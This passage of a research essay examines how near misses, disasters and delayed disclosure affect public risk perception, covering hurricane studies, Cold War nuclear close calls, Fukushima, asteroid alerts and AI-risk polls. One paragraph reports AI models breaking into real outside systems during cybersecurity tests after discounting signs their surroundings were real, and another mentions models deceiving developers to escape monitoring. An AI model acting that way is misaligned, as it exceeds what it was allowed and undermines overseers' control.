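Her experiments suggest that people easily draw the reassuring conclusion. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked people whether they would buy flood insurance. Participants with information about an earlier near miss, in which they had escaped damage by chance, were less likely to buy it. In a companion experiment, people decided whether to evacuate from a hurricane after being told the probability of damage, which the researchers varied. Near-miss information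 still had a strong effect. Both experiments included risk analysts and specialists in natural disasters as well as members of the public. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, the specialists with a prior near miss also chose less insurance, and in some cases none.

The people who felt reassured in these scenarios were mistaken, because the researchers had specified that chance prevented the damage, and escaping one storm by luck doesn't make the next one less dangerous. Outside an experiment, people aren't told how much of the outcome was luck. If a levee holds back a flood, that is some evidence that it is strong, so a resident who worries less afterwards may be reasoning well.

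Near misses can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people made riskier choices after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, likewise trace people's later behaviour to how they interpret the event. Tinsley also argues that near misses precede many man-made disasters, and that organisations often fail to make the changes that could prevent the next disaster.

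Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, included a comparison group that heard nothing about the past. People who knew of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than either this group or people who knew of a near miss with obvious damage. Knowing of a harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which explained at least part of the effect, but it did not change their willingness to take risks.

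A nuclear false alarm causes no physical damage, so these findings suggest that people will tend to find it reassuring. But accounts of nuclear close calls usually dwell on the one officer whose decision prevented a war, which makes them less reassuring. The experiments did not cover nuclear war, so we can only guess which influence is stronger.

### Reactions to a real hurricane and an imaginary reactor

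Choices about imaginary storms may not predict how people react to real ones. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys from before and after a real near miss. Between 29 August and 2 September 2019, while forecasters still thought Dorian could strike Florida, interviewers telephoned 871 people in flood-prone areas there. Dorian reached Category 5, the highest level, and then missed the state. Several months later, the researchers surveyed 255 of the same households again.

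They compared four measures: worry about flooding, concern about its consequences, the estimated yearly chance of a flood at home and the estimated cost of repairs. All four were lower after the storm had passed, but only the fall in worry was statistically significant, from an average of 2.6 to 2.4 (P = 0.017). Even this result is fragile, because a strict correction for four comparisons would require P to be below 0.0125. There was also no survey from before the storm, so worry may have returned to its usual level once the danger was over, without people having learned anything from the near miss.

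The pattern in Florida fits Dillon's view that near misses change how dangerous a hazard seems rather than how likely people judge it to be. Worry fell, while estimates of the probability did not change significantly. The field survey and laboratory results differ on willingness to take risks. De Wolf and colleagues found that average risk aversion fell from 3.9 during the threat to 2.8 afterwards, a much larger change than the one in worry.

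An older field study found almost no harmful effect on behaviour. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter concluded that this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in the same communities' decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. An official order to leave may have made the danger seem real even though the storm missed, whereas participants in the experiments only read about an escape.

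*Public Response to a Near‐Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario Varying in Causal Attributions* (Cui, Rosoff and John, 2018) describes an experiment in which 773 participants followed a simulated accident. A nuclear reactor lost coolant before something halted the process. The researchers varied the cause (a software failure, a cyberattack or an earthquake), what stopped the accident (a fail-safe design, an expert's intervention or a coincidence), and whether a radiation leak was still possible afterwards.

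If people paid close attention to luck, those who read that a coincidence had stopped the accident should have been the most alarmed, but Cui and colleagues emphasise other effects. People felt worse, saw more risk and were more inclined to stay away when the cause was external, such as an earthquake, than when it was internal, such as a software failure. They also reacted more strongly when a leak remained possible. If these findings about a power station carry over to weapons, people should react less strongly to nuclear false alarms, because many began with faulty equipment and they are usually long over by the time the public hears of them.

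### When nuclear close calls became public

Three of the best-known nuclear close calls of the Cold War took years to reach the public.

| Close call | Date | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet submarine B-59 | October 1962 | US destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the submarine during the Cuban missile crisis. Its captain reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and other officers calmed him | 2002 |
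| Petrov false alarm | September 1983 | Soviet satellites reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false | 1990s |
| Able Archer 83 | November 1983 | Some Soviet air units went on nuclear alert during a NATO exercise | In outline by 1990, an official US review in 2015, and the memo that prompted it in 2021 |

The delay varied. In November 1979, a training tape made American computers show a Soviet missile attack, and newspapers reported the mistake within days. Disclosure of the cases in the table depended mainly on Soviet sources, who could speak freely only as the Soviet Union weakened or after it collapsed. But key American documents on Able Archer also took more than thirty years to appear, which Soviet secrecy does not explain.

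The evidence for these cases is also uneven. The torpedo story rests largely on the memory of one officer aboard B-59, and other Soviet submariners have disputed it. If Petrov had passed on the warning as genuine, his superiors might still have waited for ground radar to confirm it. Late disclosure makes such doubts harder to settle, because witnesses forget or die.

### Able Archer from exercise to archive

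NATO held Able Archer, its yearly exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, from 2 to 11 November 1983. Relations with Moscow were unusually bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and in October the United States had invaded Grenada. The exercise also differed from earlier ones, according to a British report from March 1984 quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that seeks the release of government records. NATO had substantially changed its message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and the script took its forces through several stages of alert instead of starting at the highest.

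Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity but told his commander that there was too little evidence to raise the alert level of American forces. They kept the level unchanged, and the exercise ended without incident.

In January 1989, while retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Perroots circulated a memo about that week. He wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", and asked what might have happened if American forces had begun a precautionary alert of their own. He thought officials might be "whistling through the graveyard" when they said, as they often had, that they would have detected any real Soviet alert. Two senior CIA officials replied that his concerns were partly legitimate, and that another officer in his position might have recommended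 an alert with serious risks of escalation.

The memo prompted an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the intelligence agencies' work. The board drew on more than 75 interviews and finished a 94-page report in 1990. The board concluded that the United States might have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to, and that the intelligence assessments given to the president had understated the danger. It also praised Perroots for avoiding escalation.

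The public learned this in stages. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, described a Soviet scare over Able Archer in a 1990 book written with the historian Christopher Andrew. The board's report stayed secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive won its release after 12 years. Outsiders first learned then that Perroots had written a memo. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the group sued the Defense Intelligence Agency for the memo, and the agency said it had lost its copy. Historians at the State Department found another in CIA files and published it in the official series *Foreign Relations of the United States* in February 2021, 37 years after the exercise.

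The government later withdrew the text. The National Security Archive had also sued the CIA for its copy of the original, and in October 2022 a federal judge ruled that the agency could withhold it even though the text was already public. By then the State Department's volume had been missing from its website for months, and officials cited technical reasons. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024. In 2025 the department republished the volume without the 15 pages that contained the memo, the CIA's reply and related material.

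*The Washington Post* reported the removal in November 2025. A State Department official told the newspaper that the courts had upheld withholding the information and that the department did not have to notify the public. The National Security Archive objects that the appeals court had not addressed deleting a published record, and that some of the deleted pages were not part of the lawsuit. It says this is the first time the department is known to have removed declassified documents from a published volume of the series. The group has put copies online, so determined researchers can still find most of what was deleted, but people who consult only the official history will see just a shorter note on the scare.

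### The case that historians overstated the danger

Some historians doubt that Able Archer was a close call. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, argues that what matters is what Soviet leaders believed, and that Eastern bloc records are the best evidence of this, not American memos. East Germany's defence minister briefed his country's leader on the exercise without alarm. An East German military report said the rehearsal of nuclear war did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page.

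Soviet officers interviewed later mostly agreed. Andrian Danilevich, who advised the Soviet General Staff on nuclear doctrine, remembered a period of great tension in 1983 but said nobody had expected an imminent attack. Another general said that Soviet listeners monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. They may therefore have been confident that they were watching an exercise.

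Miles also questions what the Soviet alert meant. American analysts concluded in 1984 that Moscow would have readied far more than selected air units if it had thought NATO might attack. Miles says the report about the 4th Air Army does not prove that crews had loaded live nuclear weapons onto aircraft. He also finds Gordievsky's evidence weak. Moscow had set up a programme called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, but Gordievsky later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take it seriously. In Miles's account, Soviet leaders spread fear of war to build opposition to the new American missiles in Europe. He names Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny as other historians who have used Eastern bloc sources to challenge the idea that nuclear war came close.

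Neither side of this debate has seen all the evidence. Some Politburo records are still secret. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was in hospital and may have discussed the exercise there without leaving a written record. Retired officers may not want to admit that they were frightened or misjudged an exercise. The advisory board wrote its alarming report before historians could use the Eastern bloc archives.

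Much of the disagreement arises because Miles and Perroots are discussing different dangers. Miles makes a good case that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and were not about to launch one. Perroots was asking what would have happened if the Americans had matched the Soviet alert, which would have been dangerous even with calm leaders in Moscow. Each side might have taken the other's preparations as a reason to prepare further, and a local commander could have made a mistake. How likely this was depends on decisions that nobody had to make, because the Americans did not match the alert.

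The deletion of the 15 pages also takes evidence from both sides of the argument. The pages contained Perroots's warning, but also a record of Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalling in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid. Miles uses this recollection as evidence against the war scare. The National Security Archive contrasts it with Reagan's diary for 18 November 1983, in which he called the Soviets "so paranoid about being attacked" and wanted to reassure them.

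### How missing cases change an estimate

Secrecy can make nuclear war look less likely than it is. A simple way to estimate the yearly risk is to multiply the number of close calls by the chance that each one escalates, then divide by the number of years:

yearly risk ≈ (close calls × chance of escalation) / years

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the British think tank Chatham House, listed 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. If each had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the average risk over those 40 years was 13 × 0.05 / 40, or about 1.6% a year. Someone who knew only the three cases in the table would get about 0.4% a year from the same calculation. The 5% is only an illustration, and a nuclear war would not necessarily cause extinction.

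Each disputed case also matters more when the list is short. If Able Archer was not a close call, the estimate from three cases falls by a third, to 0.25%, while the estimate from 13 cases falls only to 1.5%.

But every close call that ended safely is also some evidence that such events tend to end safely. If each of the 13 known cases had carried an even chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been 1 in 8,192. At 5% each, it would have been about even. Laplace's rule of succession, the formula applied earlier to Mount Vesuvius, gives a 1 in 15 chance that the next close call escalates after 13 that did not, and a 1 in 5 chance after three. If these figures replace the 5%, the yearly risk is about 2.2% with 13 known cases and 1.5% with three, so most of the gap between the two estimates disappears.

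The rule is too pessimistic about short records because it initially treats every probability of escalation as equally plausible. Still, it shows that learning about more close calls should raise someone's estimate of the danger a lot only if they already have a fairly firm view of how dangerous each one was. Concluding that "the system held" can therefore be reasonable, unless people count the safe endings and overlook how often close calls have happened.

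Even a fourfold rise in the estimate might not change what people want from government, since the priorities Coleman and colleagues measured hardly changed when people's estimates did.

### Whether the delay itself matters

No published study appears to isolate the effect of delayed disclosure on public opinion. In a survey experiment, researchers could give everyone the same account of a close call, tell some that it happened last month and others forty years ago, and ask how high a priority nuclear risk should be. Comparing real cases is less useful, because the 1979 false alarm and the B-59 incident differed in much more than how soon people heard about them.

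Late disclosure probably reduces a close call's effect on the public. Americans' concern rose sharply during the Cuban missile crisis, when they knew they were in danger, but they did not know about the torpedo on B-59. By the time they could read about it, the crisis had been over for forty years and the Soviet Union no longer existed, so a reader could reasonably treat the story as history. The results of Cui and colleagues are consistent with this, since their participants were more alarmed while the outcome was still in doubt.

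Late disclosure could also strengthen the reaction. People who discover that their government hid a danger for decades may stop trusting what it says about current ones. In Florida, de Wolf and colleagues found that people with less trust in local officials' ability to limit floods were more concerned about flooding. This is only a correlation, and it is weak evidence of how people would react to learning an old secret.

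### How soon the public hears about AI incidents

In 2026 AI companies disclosed some failures much sooner. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

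None of these incidents came close to killing everyone, so they are close calls only in a loose sense. Someone who blames the misconfiguration can conclude that engineers will fix it, but someone who looks at how the models behaved has more reason to worry about the next mistake.

Prompt disclosure can still be incomplete. In November 2026, the evaluator METR published a report on how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The redactions concerned the pace of research, not the break-ins, but they again left outsiders with a conclusion and without much of the evidence for it.

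Legal deadlines are short but cover few close calls. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's equivalent, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice for the most capable models gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

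California's definition mostly requires that someone has died or been injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so the 15-day deadline probably did not apply to them.

These deadlines also apply to reports made to officials, not to the public. American officials were already assessing the Soviet reaction to Able Archer in the spring of 1984. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, its emergency services office will publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and omits the companies' names.

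## What disasters, films and asteroid alerts change

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Extinction can't be a focusing event because nobody would be left to respond, so the evidence comes from smaller disasters, a television film about nuclear war, and asteroids that missed the Earth or did limited harm.

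### How attention becomes policy

John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book on how governments choose what to work on. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the three streams in his theory: problems that compete for officials' attention, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, which covers who holds power, what interest groups want and what officials think the public feels. When the streams come together, advocates have a short time to push a policy through. A disaster mostly affects the first stream. The attention it draws can pass without any new law if nobody has a proposal ready, no organised group is pressing for it, or the people in power oppose it.

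The political scientist Thomas Birkland made Kingdon's loose definition stricter. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes or reveals harm to a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time, which rules out a close call that stays secret for decades. COVID-19 fits the definition poorly because it spread over months and reached every country. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

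How much an accident changes policy depends on the circumstances, as two American cases show. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for 14 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Birkland argues that this was because its effects were intangible and politicians were already divided over nuclear power.

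Attention can even strengthen a deadlock. DeLeo and colleagues point out that after school shootings, each side promotes its own account of the problem, and often no law follows. They also cite research in which repeated experience of the same problem led to change, but single events seldom did. A new law doesn't prove that officials learned anything, since many such laws just give more money to existing programmes.

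### Why attention fades

*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in American domestic politics. Experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is at first confident that society can solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and require sacrifices, often from themselves. They become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about the problem, and a newer issue takes its place. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

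Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt only a minority directly, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to lack lasting excitement. Nuclear weapons fit fairly well, because they harm few people from day to day and many voters believe their country's arsenal protects them. Asteroids don't fit the second condition, because nobody benefits from them.

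Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of it with 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade, and in areas where the data allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. The figure is rough. Peters and Hogwood list education among the areas compared, although their own data show its activity peaking in the 1970s, too late for a comparison. Housing activity peaked in the 1940s and was no higher afterwards than before. Reorganising an agency also doesn't necessarily reduce the problem it works on.

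Support for a policy can also outlast public attention to the problem. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had held up.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze had a proposal and an organisation before the most famous film about nuclear war appeared. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg and several peace groups published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread quickly, according to Wittner's sympathetic history, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In June 1982 nearly a million people joined a demonstration in New York. That autumn ten states held referendums on a freeze,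 and voters in nine approved it. Together with local referendums, these covered about a third of the American electorate.

Polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour of a freeze and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982. Some of this support was probably shallow. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982 in which 60% favoured a freeze but 43% hadn't heard of the campaign. Winning referendums in November didn't improve the campaign's reputation either. In a poll for TIME soon afterwards, 32% of Americans saw the freeze as a genuine grass-roots movement, down from 38% in June.

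The campaign failed in Kingdon's political stream. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Republican-majority Senate rejected one. President Reagan won re-election the next year and never negotiated a freeze. Maar argues that politicians used the movement's popularity to win votes while weakening its proposal. In March 1983 Reagan also announced a plan to defend against nuclear missiles, which offered frightened voters another way to feel safe. Maar's archival work shows that the White House took the campaign seriously enough to form a group to oppose it.

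Wittner thinks the movement succeeded in the longer run. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The United States and the Soviet Union later made large arms control agreements, and Wittner argues that the Western peace movement influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The change in Reagan's language fits this account well. The agreements are harder to credit to American public opinion, since they came after Gorbachev took power in 1985, by which time the press had largely lost interest in the freeze.

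### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Nuclear freeze groups organised viewing parties to attract recruits, and conservatives feared the film would frighten the public into favouring disarmament, but both sides overestimated its influence on opinion.

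For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) conducted national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. Views of nuclear war and the country's armaments stayed much the same, and the one surprising change was a gain for Reagan. A few hours may be too short for people to reconsider their politics, but Fiske cites 14 papers, with surveys taken from minutes to months after the broadcast, and reports that none found an effect on nuclear policy preferences. Support for a nuclear freeze had limited room to grow, since about three-quarters of the public already favoured one, and the film didn't argue for any particular policy.

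The film did influence what viewers imagined nuclear war would be like. They became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and their own chances of survival. They also said they thought about nuclear war more often, but this faded after several weeks. Some contacted antinuclear groups, mainly for information. Fiske found the same pattern in a 1970 study of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the real bombings, which made people more anxious without changing their policy preferences.

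Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found broader effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, gave themselves a lower chance of surviving one and had less desire to survive. Their estimates of the probability of war also changed. Fiske had concluded from the earlier papers that the film affected neither the perceived likelihood of war nor people's sense of political power, so the evidence on these two points conflicts. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents were also more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activity, although they felt less effective. This is surprising, because activists usually feel more effective than other people. The respondents may not have followed through, since stating an intention takes no effort.

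Many of these changes also occurred in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it, but other news could have contributed. On 23 November, three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles because the United States had begun deploying new ones in Europe. Differences between a survey from early November and one from December would therefore combine reactions to the film, the argument about it and the collapse of the talks.

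Comparing a film's viewers with non-viewers removes the influence of news that both groups heard, but people chose whether to watch. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation that included such a comparison, found no effect of watching. It also found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch, so the two groups differed from the start. This kind of comparison also misses any effect that publicity had on everyone.

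Polls repeated over several months show how much of the fear came first. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a master's thesis, reports the share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war in three identically worded surveys:

| Survey in 1983 | Worried "a lot" | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| June | 51% | – |
| September | 59% | A Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner |
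| December | 60% | Carl Sagan publicised nuclear winter, and ABC broadcast *The Day After* |

Nearly all of the increase came before the film and before Sagan, an astronomer, introduced nuclear winter to millions of readers of *Parade* magazine. People may have changed how they ranked nuclear war among the country's problems more than how much they worried about it. In a survey on 8 December, 18% named a concern about nuclear war as the country's most important, twice the average for that year, though 52% named the economy. Powell combined polls that asked different questions, so the doubling is uncertain, but it would match the short-lived rise in attention that Fiske describes.

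The film may have mattered more through one viewer, Reagan, who watched it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig argues in *The Day After* (2023) that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy, since Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe and continued to favour missile defence. Reagan had also been saying for 18 months that nobody could win a nuclear war, so the film could have strengthened a view he already held, which would still be important in someone with his power. Kingdon allowed for such an effect by counting a policymaker's personal experience as a focusing event.

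### Opinion after Fukushima

A reactor accident can't cause human extinction, but it is a disaster caused by a technology that people had warned about, and pollsters had asked about nuclear power for decades. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Soon afterwards WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling companies, surveyed people in 47 countries. It found that 49% supported nuclear energy, while 57% said they had supported it before the accident. In Japan the figures were 39% and 62%. People can misremember their earlier opinions, so these changes are less reliable than those measured by surveys taken both before and after the accident.

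Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, avoided the memory problem by surveying the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, March 2011 and October 2011. They found that the accident reduced acceptance. Some people stayed opposed for longer. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, studied people who had supported nuclear power about 15 months before the accident but were opposed or undecided about 20 months after it.

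Opinion recovered more fully in some countries than in others. Gallup found 57% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy in early March 2011, just before the accident, and 57% again a year later. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports that three years after the accident, fear of nuclear power in China had partly subsided, and acceptance had recovered a lot among the people whose acceptance had fallen most. But people were still more opposed to a plant in their own city than before the accident, and less tolerant of accidents. Japanese opinion took much longer to recover. In February 2023 a poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found, for the first time since the accident, that a majority (51%) supported restarting reactors. Energy prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the change wasn't only due to people forgetting the accident.

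The psychologist Wouter Poortinga had expected British acceptance of nuclear power to collapse after the Fukushima disaster, as he says it did after Chernobyl in 1986. In PoliticsHome's *Where was the Fukushima effect*, he reports no such collapse. He suggests that the British blamed the disaster on an earthquake and tsunami, which they thought unlikely at home, although an official Japanese report called it man-made. People often interpret close calls in the same reassuring way.

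Countries reacted differently to the Fukushima accident, so the accident alone cannot explain their reactions. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, which uses answers from more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, argues that earlier research had misunderstood the role of national context. The press is one possible influence. In Switzerland, according to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, coverage of nuclear energy's drawbacks stayed high after the accident, while coverage of its benefits recovered to about its earlier level. But journalists respond to public concern as well as causing it, and journalists and the public both respond to politicians.

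Germany is the clearest case of a disaster changing policy, though the disaster's effect is hard to isolate. Within days of the Fukushima accident, the government shut the country's oldest reactors, and that summer parliament voted to close all of them by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. But Germany already had a large antinuclear movement and a plan to phase out nuclear power, passed under an earlier government in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel had delayed that plan only months before the accident, and an important state election was due two weeks after it, so all the conditions in Kingdon's theory were present. Germany might have kept its reactors longer if the accident hadn't happened, but it might also have reacted much as Britain did if it had lacked the movement and the plan.

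### Three asteroid events

In July 1994 astronomers watched about twenty pieces of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as large as the Earth. In February 2013 an object about 20 metres across exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast broke windows over a wide area, and about 1,500 people sought treatment, mostly for cuts from flying glass. Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and by 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. The asteroid was about 60 metres across, large enough to destroy a city but far too small to threaten humanity.

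| Event | What already existed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Shoemaker-Levy 9, 1994 | A 1992 report for NASA, written at Congress's request, that proposed a telescope search for large asteroids | A House committee asked for a plan to find them within ten years. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of those at least a kilometre across. In the 2000s it spent about $4 million a year |
| Chelyabinsk, 2013 | A 2005 law that told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres across, and a budget of about $20 million in 2012 | A budget of about $40 million in 2014, an international warning network and, in 2016, a NASA planetary defence office |
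| 2024 YR4, 2025 | The warning network, a tested way to deflect an asteroid and a new space telescope under construction | More observations of the asteroid, but no large new programme that clearly resulted from the alert |

Specialists had begun work before each event. The committee that acted in 1994 could draw on a report from two years earlier, and a United Nations working group had been planning a warning network long before Chelyabinsk. The events probably made action faster or larger, but the budget had already grown from $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in 2012, partly because President Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid. The comet's influence is harder to judge because two popular films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out in the same year that NASA adopted its search goal.

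The 2024 YR4 alert had even less visible effect on funding. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by nearly half and ending a mission to Apophis, a much larger asteroid that will pass close to the Earth in 2029. The proposal kept NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find dangerous asteroids, but NASA had approved that project in 2022, before the alert. European governments agreed in November 2025 to fund their own mission to Apophis, but planning for it had begun before anyone discovered 2024 YR4.

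The brief alarm over 2024 YR4 was a normal result of measuring an orbit. At first astronomers knew only that in 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere along a very long strip of space, and the Earth lay within that strip. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is roughly the Earth's diameter divided by the length of the strip:

chance of impact ≈ 12,700 km / length of the strip

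If the strip of possible positions is 1,270,000 kilometres long, the chance of impact is 1%. If new observations shorten it to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once further observations place the Earth outside the strip, the chance drops almost to zero. These lengths are illustrative, but the real estimate followed the same course and fell below 0.01% within a week of its peak. A rising figure can therefore look like worsening news even when a miss is still the most likely outcome. The public alarm also lasts a few weeks at most and has a definite end.

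The effect of the asteroid events on opinion is mostly unknown because there seem to be no panel surveys around them like those for *The Day After*. YouGov polled Americans twice in the second half of 2025 on causes of extinction, but there was no matching poll from just before the alert.

### Why asteroid searches got funding without alarm

Americans rate asteroid monitoring among NASA's most important tasks. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 62% called monitoring asteroids and other objects that might hit the Earth a top priority for NASA, one point behind monitoring the climate. In 2023 the figure was 60%, the highest for any task. Only 13% in 2018 and 12% in 2023 said the same about sending astronauts to the Moon. But respondents rated each task separately, and all the tasks were ones for NASA, so the results don't show how people would rank asteroids against issues such as health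 care. There is also no sign that many people base their vote on asteroid monitoring.

The support probably helped mainly because nobody had much reason to oppose the search. At $40 million a year, it cost each American about 13 cents. Astronomers wanted the data, aerospace companies could win contracts, and no industry stood to lose. Downs expected interest in a problem to fall once people saw what they would have to give up to solve it, which here was almost nothing. The freeze campaign had far more active supporters, but it asked the government to give up weapons that officials thought essential, and it needed the Soviet Union to agree.

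Asteroids also suit a government programme because officials can measure progress. Astronomers can estimate how many large ones exist, count those they have found and calculate their paths for about a century ahead. By 2011 NASA had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and none was on course to hit the Earth. Deflecting an asteroid is also plausible. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. A much bigger asteroid would be harder to deflect and would require years of warning. Still, officials asking for money can explain what it will buy, which is difficult for most other extinction risks.

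Funding has been steadier than public attention, but not always generous. Without strong public demand, a popular programme can survive for decades and still miss its legal deadline. NASA's search budget stayed near $4 million for years after Congress set the 140-metre target in 2005, and the 2020 deadline passed with fewer than half of those asteroids found. Delays also pushed NEO Surveyor's planned launch from 2026 to 2027 or later.

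Comets from the outer solar system offer a rough check on this explanation. They could be as destructive as large asteroids, and the public hardly distinguishes between the two. But astronomers often find these comets only a year or two before they pass through the inner solar system, which is probably too late to build and launch a spacecraft to deflect one. No programme comparable to the asteroid search exists for them. This is consistent with money going to threats that are measurable and have a workable remedy, but such comets also hit the Earth much less often than asteroids do, which is a good reason to spend less on them.

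## How opinion on AI moved from 2023 to 2026

In April 2026 Americans were about as worried that AI would end humanity as they had been in April 2023. Their worry had dropped by ten points in between and then recovered. That September, AI researchers and company heads issued a series of public warnings. Pollsters soon found large majorities concerned about human survival, but most of their questions had not been asked before, so the results could not be compared with earlier ones.

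Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on public opinion about AI are rare because most surveys capture only one point in time. Two questions about the same risk can also produce results tens of percentage points apart, as they did in the American polls of April 2023, so only repeating the same question can show when opinion changed.

### The same question over three years

The main American series of polls on extinction by AI began on 3 April 2023, when YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). YouGov asked again that November. The trade publisher MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, YouGov (2025) reports two more, and YouGov (2026) reports one from spring 2026.

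| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
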